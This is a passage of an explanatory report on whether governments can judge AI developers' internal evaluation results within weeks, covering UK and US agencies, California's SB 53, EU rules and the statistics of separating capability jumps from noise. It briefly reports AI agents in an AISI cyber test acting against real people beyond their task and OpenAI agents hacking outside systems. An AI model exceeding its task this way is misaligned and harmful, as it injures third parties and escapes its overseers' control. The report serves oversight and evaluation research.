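# Can Governments Judge AI Developers' Internal Evaluation Results Within Weeks?

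## What agencies are sent and what judging it means

An internal evaluation result is a developer's measurement of its own AI model's abilities or behaviour, often made before anyone outside the company has used the model. Some of these results now go to governments, mainly to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and to a small centre in the US Commerce Department that tests advanced models. The American centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). People disagree about how much either body could work out about such a result within a few weeks.

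In an invented example, a developer tells one of these agencies that an unreleased model solved 64 of the 100 tasks in a test of hacking skill, and that its predecessor solved 40. The increase might be a capability jump, meaning a rise in what a model can do that is larger than the recent trend predicts and isn't caused by how the developer measured it. It might also come from a more generous test or luck. The company plans to release the model in a month, and an official has to decide whether to alert a minister, ask the company to wait, or do nothing.

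### What developers measure

The hacking result is a benchmark score, which is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes, with a program or a human grader checking each answer. Benchmarks are fairly cheap to rerun, and their scores are easy to compare if the models faced the same tasks under the same conditions. The percentage alone doesn't show those conditions, which include the token budget (the amount of text a model may process and produce on a task before the test stops it) and the software tools the developer puts around the model.

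A time horizon expresses a model's benchmark results in hours of skilled human work. Testers time skilled people on each task, record how often the model succeeds at tasks of each length, and fit a curve. In a common version, the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours, the model reaches 80% success only on tasks of up to 2 hours when β = 1, and only on tasks of up to about 48 minutes when β = 0.6. So an official learns rather little from "a time horizon of eight hours" unless the developer also states the success rate.

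In expert red-teaming, specialists such as penetration testers or virologists spend days or weeks trying to get dangerous help out of the model or to break the safeguards that should block it. Their findings are mostly judgements, such as a written opinion that the model was about as useful as a competent graduate student, supported by transcripts. Other experts with more time might disagree, so it is hard to compare this year's red-teaming with last year's, even if both teams did careful work.

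Some developers also study whether novices do better with the model. They randomly assign people without relevant training to two groups, give one the model and the other only ordinary internet search, and set both the same task. If 6 of 30 people succeed without the model and 12 of 30 succeed with it, the model has doubled the success rate, from 20% to 40%. Such a study measures something closer to officials' concerns than a benchmark does. It is also very hard to repeat quickly, because a second study needs sixty new novices and however many weeks the task takes.

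Other results measure how much AI speeds up the developer's own research. Companies count the share of code that AI writes, survey staff about time saved, or time researchers on similar tasks with and without the model. These methods measure quite different things. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, cite a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated roughly 90% of the company's internal code. A share that high can go with a much smaller speed-up in research. If writing code takes up 30% of a project's time, even a model that wrote all of it instantly would make the project only 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast. An outsider with access only to the model could hardly reproduce these measurements, because the evidence is in the company's working records.

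### How results reach governments

In Britain, developers give access voluntarily. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading systems before their public release, and it lists pre-deployment access and "privileged access" to companies' development approaches among its resources. It therefore receives mainly the model itself, along with some explanation from the developer. AISI's technical staff judge this material, and the institute informs policymakers across the UK and allied governments. Its research areas include cyber misuse and autonomy. Autonomy covers a model's ability to conduct AI research, so a developer's report of faster in-house research would be relevant to that work. AISI describes its access in terms of models headed for release. A company could also offer a model it plans to keep in-house, but nothing obliges it to.

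CAISI, the American centre, relies on agreements with individual companies. It announced the first ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced those deals in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which matters because a model that refuses to write malware may still be capable of it. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified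 settings.

None of this guarantees that agencies receive the developer's own results along with the model. NIST lists information-sharing as one purpose of the agreements but names no document that a company must hand over. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing or include every frontier company. Under its new name, the centre leads unclassified evaluations. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks it looks for. It has become harder to know who sees the findings. Two former officials described a recent request that the centre's officials report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story that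 ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre has also stopped publishing its research.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a second federal route, for hacking ability only. The text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In section 3 Trump directed several agencies to build a classified process for assessing models' advanced cyber capabilities, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with two main uses for a developer:

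- A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation.
- A developer can give the government access to a covered model "for a period of up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", meaning outside organisations that get the model early.

The section closes by ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

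The order sets a maximum of thirty days but no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the terms. The developer hands over the model. Nothing in the section obliges it to supply its own test results, though one would expect it to do so when it asks for a determination. The period is also counted back from a planned release date, which a model intended only for the company's own staff does not have. A company could still submit such a model for a determination, but it would not have to. The order does not cover sudden gains in a model's biological knowledge or in its ability to speed up AI research.

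*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, says that staying out carries no penalty but may put companies at a disadvantage for government contracts and early access. The Congressional Research Service saw potential gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, agencies draw the criteria narrowly, or the review is too short to identify the risks. The White House finished the framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026) but had not released it to the public by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Little is publicly known about how agencies have run the classified tests. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the NSA director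 both sets and applies the standard, and that the order contains no public definition of a covered frontier model. Without that definition, a developer reading the order could not tell whether 64 tasks out of 100 is above the threshold.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a written summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as the model giving expert-level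 help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Developers submit the summaries through a secure portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

Companies must send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify themselves. That timing alone makes the summaries a poor fit for judgement within weeks. On the three-month schedule, a company that measures a jump in capability the day after filing could wait about 90 days before the next summary, and if jumps fall at random through the quarter, the average wait is about 45 days. The duty covers only assessments of catastrophic risk, so a company that sees a big gain on a hacking test has nothing to summarise unless it turns the result into such an assessment. Kwon and Casper note that the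 state receives the summaries without the underlying evaluation data, and that the law has no mechanism for independent verification.

Inside the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The statute explicitly requires the office to review reports of critical safety incidents, and explicitly allows it to pass them on to the Governor or the federal government. It has no matching duty or power for the internal-use summaries. An official who noticed something alarming in one might well find a way to share it, but the authority to do so would have to come from somewhere else.

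SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results before or when they release a model. This requirement doesn't cover models that never leave the company. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. Developers must report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the definition of an incident is narrow and mostly requires death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The law did not cover the hacking of outside systems by OpenAI's agents in 2026, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

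The law is based on the idea that companies know more than the state does. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes SB 53 as trusting developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. For internal results, the arrangements for trusting developers are much further along than those for checking their claims. New York also requires quarterly summaries of internal use. In November 2026 California's government published recommendations that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These proposals would need further steps to become binding.

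The European Union's rules for general-purpose models, in force since August 2025, are also binding. As Kwon and Casper read the AI Act and its Code of Practice, a company must produce a detailed Model Report when it places such a model on the market, and the European Commission's AI Office then reads it. For systems that stay inside the company, the main document is a high-level Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company manages risk in general and need not contain any particular test result. In-house use seems to fall under the Act, since the research exemption covers only systems that a company develops and uses solely for science. Providers of the riskiest models must reassess them when capabilities change materially, but the provider decides what counts as material, including whether the 24 points in the invented case do.

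Where a government gets the model, then, the developer has volunteered it, and where the law compels something, a document arrives.

| Channel | What arrives | Who judges it | Compulsory? | Models used only in-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's arrangements | Access to the model, some insight into how the company built it | AISI technical staff | No | If the developer offers one |
| CAISSI agreements | Access to the model, often with weaker safeguards | CAISSI, sometimes with other agencies | No | Possible; CAISI had tested unreleased models |
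| Executive Order 14409, section 3 | Access for up to 30 days, cyber ability only | NSA, consulting others | No | Only if the developer submits one |
| California's SB 53 | Confidential written summaries, usually quarterly | Office of Emergency Services | Yes | Yes |
| EU rules | Model Report at market entry, general framework | The Commission's AI Office | Yes | General framework only |

### Reading, re-analysis and replication

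An agency can judge a result at three depths. Reading means checking the claims in the developer's report, re-analysis means reworking the raw data behind those claims, and replication means running the agency's own tests on the model. The hacking score is an example of what an agency can learn at each depth and what the developer has to hand over.

Reading requires only a reasonably detailed report and somebody at the company who answers questions. A careful reader of the method notes might find that the new model had a budget of ten million tokens per task and the old one only two million, which makes the comparison unfair to the old model. The reader still cannot tell how many of the 24 points came from the larger budget.

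Re-analysis requires the developer to hand over a record of every attempt at every task, including the transcript and the reason the attempt ended. Companies have reason to hesitate, since transcripts can expose their tools and sometimes contain dangerous material. Suppose the company agrees, and the logs show that the new model found the answer in a leftover file in 6 of its 64 successes, which lowers its score to 58. They also show that 18 of the old model's 60 failures happened because the token budget ran out. With more tokens, the old model might have solved anywhere from none to all of those 18 tasks, so its fair score is between 40 and 58, and the gap between the models is between 0 and 18 points. The analyst now knows much better what is uncertain, but logs can't show how a run would have gone if the test had continued.

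Replication would settle the question, but the agency needs access to both models, ideally with safeguards reduced, plus the test tasks and the computing power to run them. It also needs help with elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, surrounding software and compute. Suppose it reruns the old model on the 18 unfinished tasks with ten million tokens each, and the model solves 7. The old score becomes 47 and the gap 11 points, which is a real improvement but less than half of what the developer reported. Replication could also have widened the gap, since the new model might have scored well above 64 if the agency's staff had found better prompts than the company had.

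An agency also has to be able to run dangerous tests safely. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations, which had internet access to mimic a real attacker, had taken sustained action against real people beyond the remit of their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened internet controls and set up real-time monitoring. It did not announce that it could resume most evaluation work until around 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a developer had reported a jump in a model's hacking ability during the pause, AISI could have read the report and perhaps reanalysed the data, but the most relevant tests were on hold.

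The channels don't all allow the same depth of review. California's summaries and the EU's documents allow only reading, and they give agencies little to read about in-house models. The voluntary arrangements and the executive order allow replication, but an agency may well have the model without the developer's logs. It could then produce its own score but not explain why the company's differs. Among the laws and bills that Kwon and Casper compare, only the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let regulators request code, data and model weights, and they would first have to know which companies to investigate.

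### The argument that governments could not keep up

A pessimist can combine these points to argue that no agency could judge such results in time. The argument below is a reconstruction, though parts of it appear in the sources already named. Ziosi and colleagues say that companies hold much of the technical expertise, the Congressional Research Service worries that a review may be too short, and Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which oversight needs information that only oversight could compel.

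1. A sound judgement of an internal evaluation result needs more than reading the developer's report.
2. Going further within weeks needs skilled staff, cleared access, compute and the developer's cooperation.
3. Agencies lack enough of these.
4. So agencies must either accept the developer's account or decide late.

The following sections test each premise against real cases. The invented score supports premise 1, because an official could not tell an 18-point gap from no gap by reading alone. But the precision an official needs depends on the decision. If the only question is whether the new model can do something no earlier model could, one well-documented success in the developer's report may be enough, and the size of the gap hardly matters.

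The case for premise 2 depends on the kind of result. With the model and enough compute, a competent team might rerun a hacking benchmark in days, but a novice study can't finish until its participants have done their tasks. The agency also doesn't need to employ all the skilled staff itself if it can call on outside evaluators. Premise 3 is a factual question about particular agencies, and the answer may differ between London and Washington.

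Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if an agency must either accept the developer's account or decide late. An agency could also act on a partial judgement, for example by asking the company to hold the model back for two weeks, or to release it to a small group first, while the tests continue. Ziosi and colleagues describe the general problem as an evidence dilemma, in which governments risk entrenching ineffective policies if they respond too early and may leave society exposed to serious risks if they delay. A short, reversible request is less likely than a permanent rule to entrench an ineffective policy. The company might not agree to one, though, since it is free to refuse under the voluntary channels.

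## How to tell a capability jump from noise

After the agency's reruns in the invented example, the old model has solved 47 of the 100 hacking tasks and the new one 58. Before calling this a capability jump, an official has to rule out two other explanations. Luck could produce an 11-point gap between two equally able models. Or the new model could be better only by about as much as you'd expect of any model released a few months later.

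The official sees only a model's score, which can be written as S = A + M + E. A is the model's ability on the kind of task being tested. M is whatever the measuring method adds or takes away, for example through a larger token budget. E is noise, the variation that would appear even if the model's ability had not changed. Let T be the ability that the recent trend predicts for a model finished on the same date. A capability jump has happened if A is above T by more than models usually scatter around the trend.

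When a field is improving, nearly every leading model scores higher than the one before, so officials should expect higher scores and new records even without a jump. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. The news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on the index in June 2026, with 161 against 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch's later figures are 162.48 and 161.71, so the recalculation changed each model's score by more than the gap between them. Fable 5's record score of 162.48 was about half a point above Epoch's trend line, which stood at 161.95 on the day the model came out.

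Crossing a threshold differs from a jump because a threshold is a fixed level. If the line is 60 tasks out of 100, a model that goes from 59 to 61 crosses it without a jump, while one that goes from 10 to 50 may have jumped without crossing it. Noise matters a good deal near the line. A model that would solve 58% of such tasks in the long run has roughly a 38% chance of scoring 60 or more on a given hundred. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA has to judge a model against a threshold, which it could do without deciding whether there was a jump.

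### How many tasks it takes

A benchmark's tasks are a sample from all the tasks its makers might have written, and a different hundred would have given a different score. Suppose one model solves 50 of 100 tasks and another solves 60 of a different hundred of the same kind. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the gap that sampling alone produces, is

√(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) = √0.0049 = 0.07,

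or 7 points. The observed gap is only 1.4 times that. Two equally able models would differ by 10 points or more, in one direction or the other, about 15% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −4 to +24 points, so the new model might be slightly worse or enormously better.

The test is also too weak to find a real improvement reliably. If the second model really is 10 points better, a comparison on 100 tasks each, at the usual 5% significance level, will detect this only about 30% of the time. Statisticians call that figure the power of the test and usually aim for 80%. The number of tasks per model needed to reach it is

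(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.10² ≈ 385,

where 1.96 is the cut-off for 5% significance and 0.84 is the extra margin for 80% power. The 0.25 and 0.24 are the variances from the previous formula. Because the gap is squared in the denominator, small improvements get expensive fast, and detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take about 1,560 tasks per model.

Large rises can be detected with relatively few tasks. In the invented example, the developer's original claim, 40 against 64, is a gap of 3.5 standard errors, and about 64 tasks per model would have been enough to detect it. After the agency's checks, the gap was 11 points, which is only 1.6 standard errors. The original claim looked statistically strong but overstated the gap, and the corrected gap could be due to chance.

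### Using the same tasks twice

These calculations assume the models faced different tasks. Usually they face the same ones, which makes the difference between their scores less noisy, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores and mostly cancels out. The uncertainty then depends mainly on the tasks that one model solves and the other fails. Suppose that in the 50-to-60 case the new model solves 13 tasks that the old one failed, and fails 3 that the old one solved. The gap is still 10 points, but its standard error is √(13 + 3 − 10²/100)/100, or 3.9 points, so the gap is now 2.6 standard errors. Reaching 80% power would take about 120 tasks instead of 385.

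How much pairing helps depends on whether the new model still solves most of the tasks the old one did. If the new model solves 30 tasks that the old one failed and fails 20 that it solved, the standard error goes back up to 7 points, the same as without pairing. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a mid-2026 study of several agent benchmarks, found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. If the new hacking model's 11-point gap comes from solving 21 tasks that the old one failed and failing 10 that it solved, the gap is 2.0 standard errors, right at the conventional cut-off.

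An agency needs task-by-task results for both models to make this calculation. This is a modest request, because a list of passes and failures contains none of the sensitive material found in transcripts. If a developer reports only two percentages, the agency has to use the weaker comparison.

### Why repeating the runs is not enough

A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators often run every task several times. That reduces one kind of noise and leaves the other alone. With n tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is

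task variance/n + run variance/(nK).

Task variance measures how much the model's chance of success differs from task to task. Run variance measures how much results differ between attempts at the same task. The number of repeats, K, appears only in the second term, so more repeats can't shrink the first. For example, a model that succeeds half the time overall might have a task variance of 0.15 and a run variance of 0.10. The two must add up to 0.25 for pass/fail results that average 50%.

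| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 4.2 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 3.9 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 points |

Running 400 different tasks once each gives a much more precise estimate than running 100 tasks four times each. Even 10,000 runs on the same 100 tasks are barely more precise than 400. An analyst who treated those 10,000 runs as independent trials would calculate a standard error of 0.5 points, almost eight times too small, and would judge many differences significant that aren't. This matters for an agency in a hurry because repeating runs takes only compute, while writing good new hacking tasks takes people and time.

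Repeating runs does help answer a narrower question. In February 2026 CAISI and another NIST laboratory published *NIST AI 800-3*, a report on the statistics of benchmarks. NIST's summary, *New Report*, explains that evaluators tend to report one accuracy figure without saying which of two things it measures. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Task variance does not add to the error in benchmark accuracy, because the tasks are fixed. Ten runs of each of the 100 tasks above would therefore bring the standard error down to 1 point for benchmark accuracy, but leave it at about 4 points for generalized accuracy.

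NIST found that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The rise from 47 to 58 might well be such a case. The new model did better on those hundred tasks, but it is less certain to be better at hacking tasks of that kind in general. An official worried about attackers should normally want generalized accuracy, since attackers aren't limited to the tasks in a benchmark.

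The NIST report recommends that evaluators decide whether they are measuring benchmark accuracy (on a fixed set of questions) or generalized accuracy (on the wider population of similar questions), use a method that fits, adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. The usual method, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy and needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, and treat the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. On data from 22 leading models and three benchmarks, this method gave similar accuracy estimates with narrower intervals. It requires more assumptions, though evaluators can check some of them.

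Evaluators can also use statistical mixed models to see where extra effort would help most. The AI models that NIST studied averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables of data and one about whether logical arguments are valid. Their answers to the same question were more consistent across attempts in the table set than in the logic set, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. Evaluators should therefore use spare compute to repeat the logic questions and spare question-writers to write more table questions.

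Some of the repeats are unnecessary. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool that keeps sampling a task until the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In nine settings on public benchmarks, it cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. An agency would probably save less on long hacking tests, because evaluators can run only a handful of attempts at each. Stopping early is also risky when success is rare. A model that fails a hundred times in a row could still have a 3% chance of success, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

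Adding more tasks to a benchmark also has limits. An agent benchmark tests a model together with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions, and some models suit some scaffolds better than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks to measure how much of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between models. Reliability, on a scale from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise), was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold but 0.15 to 0.84 for models alone.

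With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark approaches

V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/a),

where a is the number of scaffolds, V(model) is the variance due to the models themselves, and V(model × scaffold) is the variance due to particular models suiting particular scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, a benchmark with one scaffold can never get beyond 0.5, and one with two scaffolds can never get beyond 0.67. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many extra tasks would raise the reliability of the rankings they studied by no more than about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine different benchmarks did much better and raised projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. That advice suits an agency that wants to know which model is best at agent work in general. It is less useful for a question about hacking alone,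 since customer-service tasks would add nothing.

### Graders, and the best of many results

Some hacking tasks can be graded by checking for a hidden code, but many tests rely on people or another AI model to judge the answers, and these graders make mistakes. If a model's true success rate is 50%, a grader that wrongly fails 10% of successes will give it 45%, and one that wrongly passes 10% of failures will give it 55%. A developer that switches from the first grader to the second between two equally able models can therefore report a 10-point rise, which more data won't remove. Using the same grader for both models does less harm. If it makes each kind of mistake 10% of the time, a true rise from 50% to 60% is measured as a rise from 50% to 58%. The easiest remedy is to regrade the old model's answers with the new grader. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* presents a statistical framework for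 assessing how reliable AI graders are.

Developers run many tests and may report the most striking results. Suppose a company runs 20 independent tests on a model that is no better than the last one, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of tests and require significance at 0.25%. The 24-point rise in the invented example would pass this stricter standard, but a 10-point rise would need about 730 tasks per model, rather than 100, to have an 80% chance of passing. The correction is too strict if the tests overlap heavily, as a company's five hacking benchmarks probably do.

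The same thing happens within a single benchmark. A developer trains a model in stages and saves versions called checkpoints. Suppose it tests ten checkpoints of equal ability once each on the 100 tasks in the table and reports the highest score. With the run variance assumed there, the best of the ten will score about 5 points above their common level by luck alone. The developer might not be trying to mislead anyone, and checkpoints do also differ in ability, as AISI found with one of Anthropic's models. An official can allow for the luck only after finding out how many tests and checkpoints there were, and the developer's report may well not include those numbers. The other remedy is to run the chosen checkpoint again, because the luck that raised its first score will not carry over.

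### How a time horizon gets its interval

A time horizon has all these problems and some of its own, since it is a point on a fitted curve. For example, AISI measures cyber time horizons on its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained hacking tasks such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that the institute timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

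AISI calculates the interval around that figure by resampling, a method called the bootstrap. It draws tasks from the suite at random, putting each one back, until it has a new suite of the same size in which some tasks appear several times and others not at all. It resamples the recorded runs of each drawn task in the same way, then fits the curve again to get a new horizon. AISI repeats this 1,000 times, and the range containing the middle 95% of the horizons is the 95% interval. Resampling tasks as well as runs avoids treating repeated runs of the same task as new evidence about hacking in general.

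The bootstrap interval accounts only for sampling error. If the experts' estimates are all 30% too long, the horizon and both ends of its interval are 30% too long as well. This error would not affect the rate of growth. But if the estimates are too long only for the longest tasks, later models will seem to have improved faster than they did.

The method breaks down at the upper end. A curve needs some failures on long tasks to show where success starts to fall, and AISI had only six tasks estimated at eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved all six every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token cap. Many resamples therefore contain almost no failures, and the fitted horizon can be almost any large number. Six tasks also cannot rule out a fairly ordinary success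 rate. If a model could solve only 61% of all tasks of that length, it could still solve all six in a random sample one time in twenty.

### AISI's trend and the two models above it

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon of leading models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model gave figures between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no one model was responsible for the trend. Results from METR, a non-profit that estimates time horizons for software engineering, implied a doubling every 4.2 months. This supports AISI's estimate, because METR used different tasks and its results would not be affected by errors in AISI's figures for how long tasks take humans. The pace depends on the token cap, and AISI later found the trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

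Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came in well above the trend. AISI wrote that it was unclear whether they were an isolated break from the earlier rate of progress or part of a new, faster trend. Its caution was justified, because there were only two models and both were close to the limit of what the suite could measure.

The arithmetic of a trend test can be done in an afternoon. Suppose a developer reports that its model's horizon is three times that of its best model three months ago, which was on the trend line. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, three months of ordinary progress multiplies the horizon by 2^(3/4.7), or 1.56. A threefold rise equals 4.7 × log₂ 3, or about 7.4 months of progress, so the new model is about 4.4 months ahead of the trend. Uncertainty about the doubling time hardly matters over such a short period, since the expected rise is 1.66-fold at 4.1 months and 1.52-fold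 at 5.0 months.

Uncertainty in the two horizon estimates matters much more. Suppose each has a 95% interval running from half the estimate to double it, and the errors are independent. Measured in doublings, each estimate has a standard error of 0.51, and the difference between them has a standard error of 0.72. The observed threefold rise is 1.58 doublings, and the expected rise is 0.64. The excess of 0.95 is 1.3 standard errors, so the official could not conclude that the rise beats the trend. If the intervals ran from two-thirds of the estimate to one and a half times it, the excess would be 2.2 standard errors. An agency that wants to detect a jump of this size therefore needs fairly precise horizon estimates, which require more long tasks.

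No single model can show that the trend has changed. Statisticians usually test for a break by checking whether two lines with different slopes fit the data better than one line does, by more than chance would explain. This test needs several models on the steeper line. In the threefold example, the horizon three months later could be about 2.4 times the original if the new model was an outlier and its successor falls back to the old line, 4.7 times if the lead lasts but growth returns to its old pace, or 9 times if horizons now triple every quarter. Evaluators can easily tell these cases apart once the next model exists, but it is nearly impossible before then.

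### What AISI found later

In the posts it listed up to late October 2026, AISI gave no verdict on whether the horizon trend had changed. But it also tested models on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to break into through a long series of steps. In its May tests, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved one range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts and another, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The difference between 6 and 3 successes is too small to tell which model is better. However, no model had completed Cooling Tower before, so a single success was enough to show that one now could.

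On 1 December AISI published results for a much harder range, called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI concluded that the results "highlight a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026", which is the closest thing to a later verdict. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre went further, titling its post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It also told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*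 (2026).

Run-to-run luck is unlikely to explain these results, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would complete 12 runs out of 12 less than one time in twenty. But all twelve runs were on one network, so n is 1 in the variance formula, and AISI learned much more about Zero Energy than about other networks of the same difficulty. The conditions also favoured the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

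A jump from no successes to all successes can also look more abrupt than the underlying change. The Last Ones has 32 steps. A model that had to complete them in a row, with a 90% chance at each, would finish about 3% of the time. At 99% a step, it would finish 72% of the time. So even if reliability improves steadily, one model can fail almost every time and the next can usually succeed. AISI also plots the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones, which would show steadier progress if there was any. The abrupt change in success may still matter more to the official, because defenders worry about whether the attack succeeds.

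### The Epoch index in November 2026

For the Epoch index, the trend and its uncertainty were available before the surprising score arrived. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the 13 models that had set records since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models. Epoch then drew a 90% prediction band around the line for the next record-holder. To calculate the band, it refitted the line to 500 bootstrap samples, added the scatter of models around each line, and took the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

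On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. At the usual rate, a five-point gain takes more than four months. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's newsletter, reported on 11 November that the score beat the earlier trend. Epoch's trend line gives 168.01 for 12 November, with a band from 164.47 to 174.05, so the new model was about 6 points, or five months, ahead of the line and almost exactly at the top of the band.

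The band is the right standard here because it allows for both measurement error and the ordinary unevenness of releases. A score of 174 is only just surprising by that standard. About one record in twenty should land above the band even if nothing has changed, so the chance of at least one doing so over 13 records is about 49%. The gap to GPT-6 Astra is no clearer evidence of a jump. Recent record-holders have 90% intervals of about three points either way, so two such scores five points apart differ by 1.9 standard errors if their errors are independent.

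Later that month Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. A second company's model at the same level makes it less likely that the first score was a fluke. This is somewhat weaker evidence than a fully independent result, because both scores come from the same index and any peculiarity in its benchmarks would affect both. An index of general capability is also a poor measure of hacking ability in particular, so a cyber agency would still need its own tests.

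Epoch AI has confirmed a break in this index before. In a separate analysis, it found that the best score had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons had sped up by 40% in October 2024. That analysis includes Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, so Epoch confirmed the change in the index at least 19 months after the date it gives for it. Epoch's newer fit starts the faster trend in September 2024, five months later than the first estimate.

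## Why a sound-looking score can mislead

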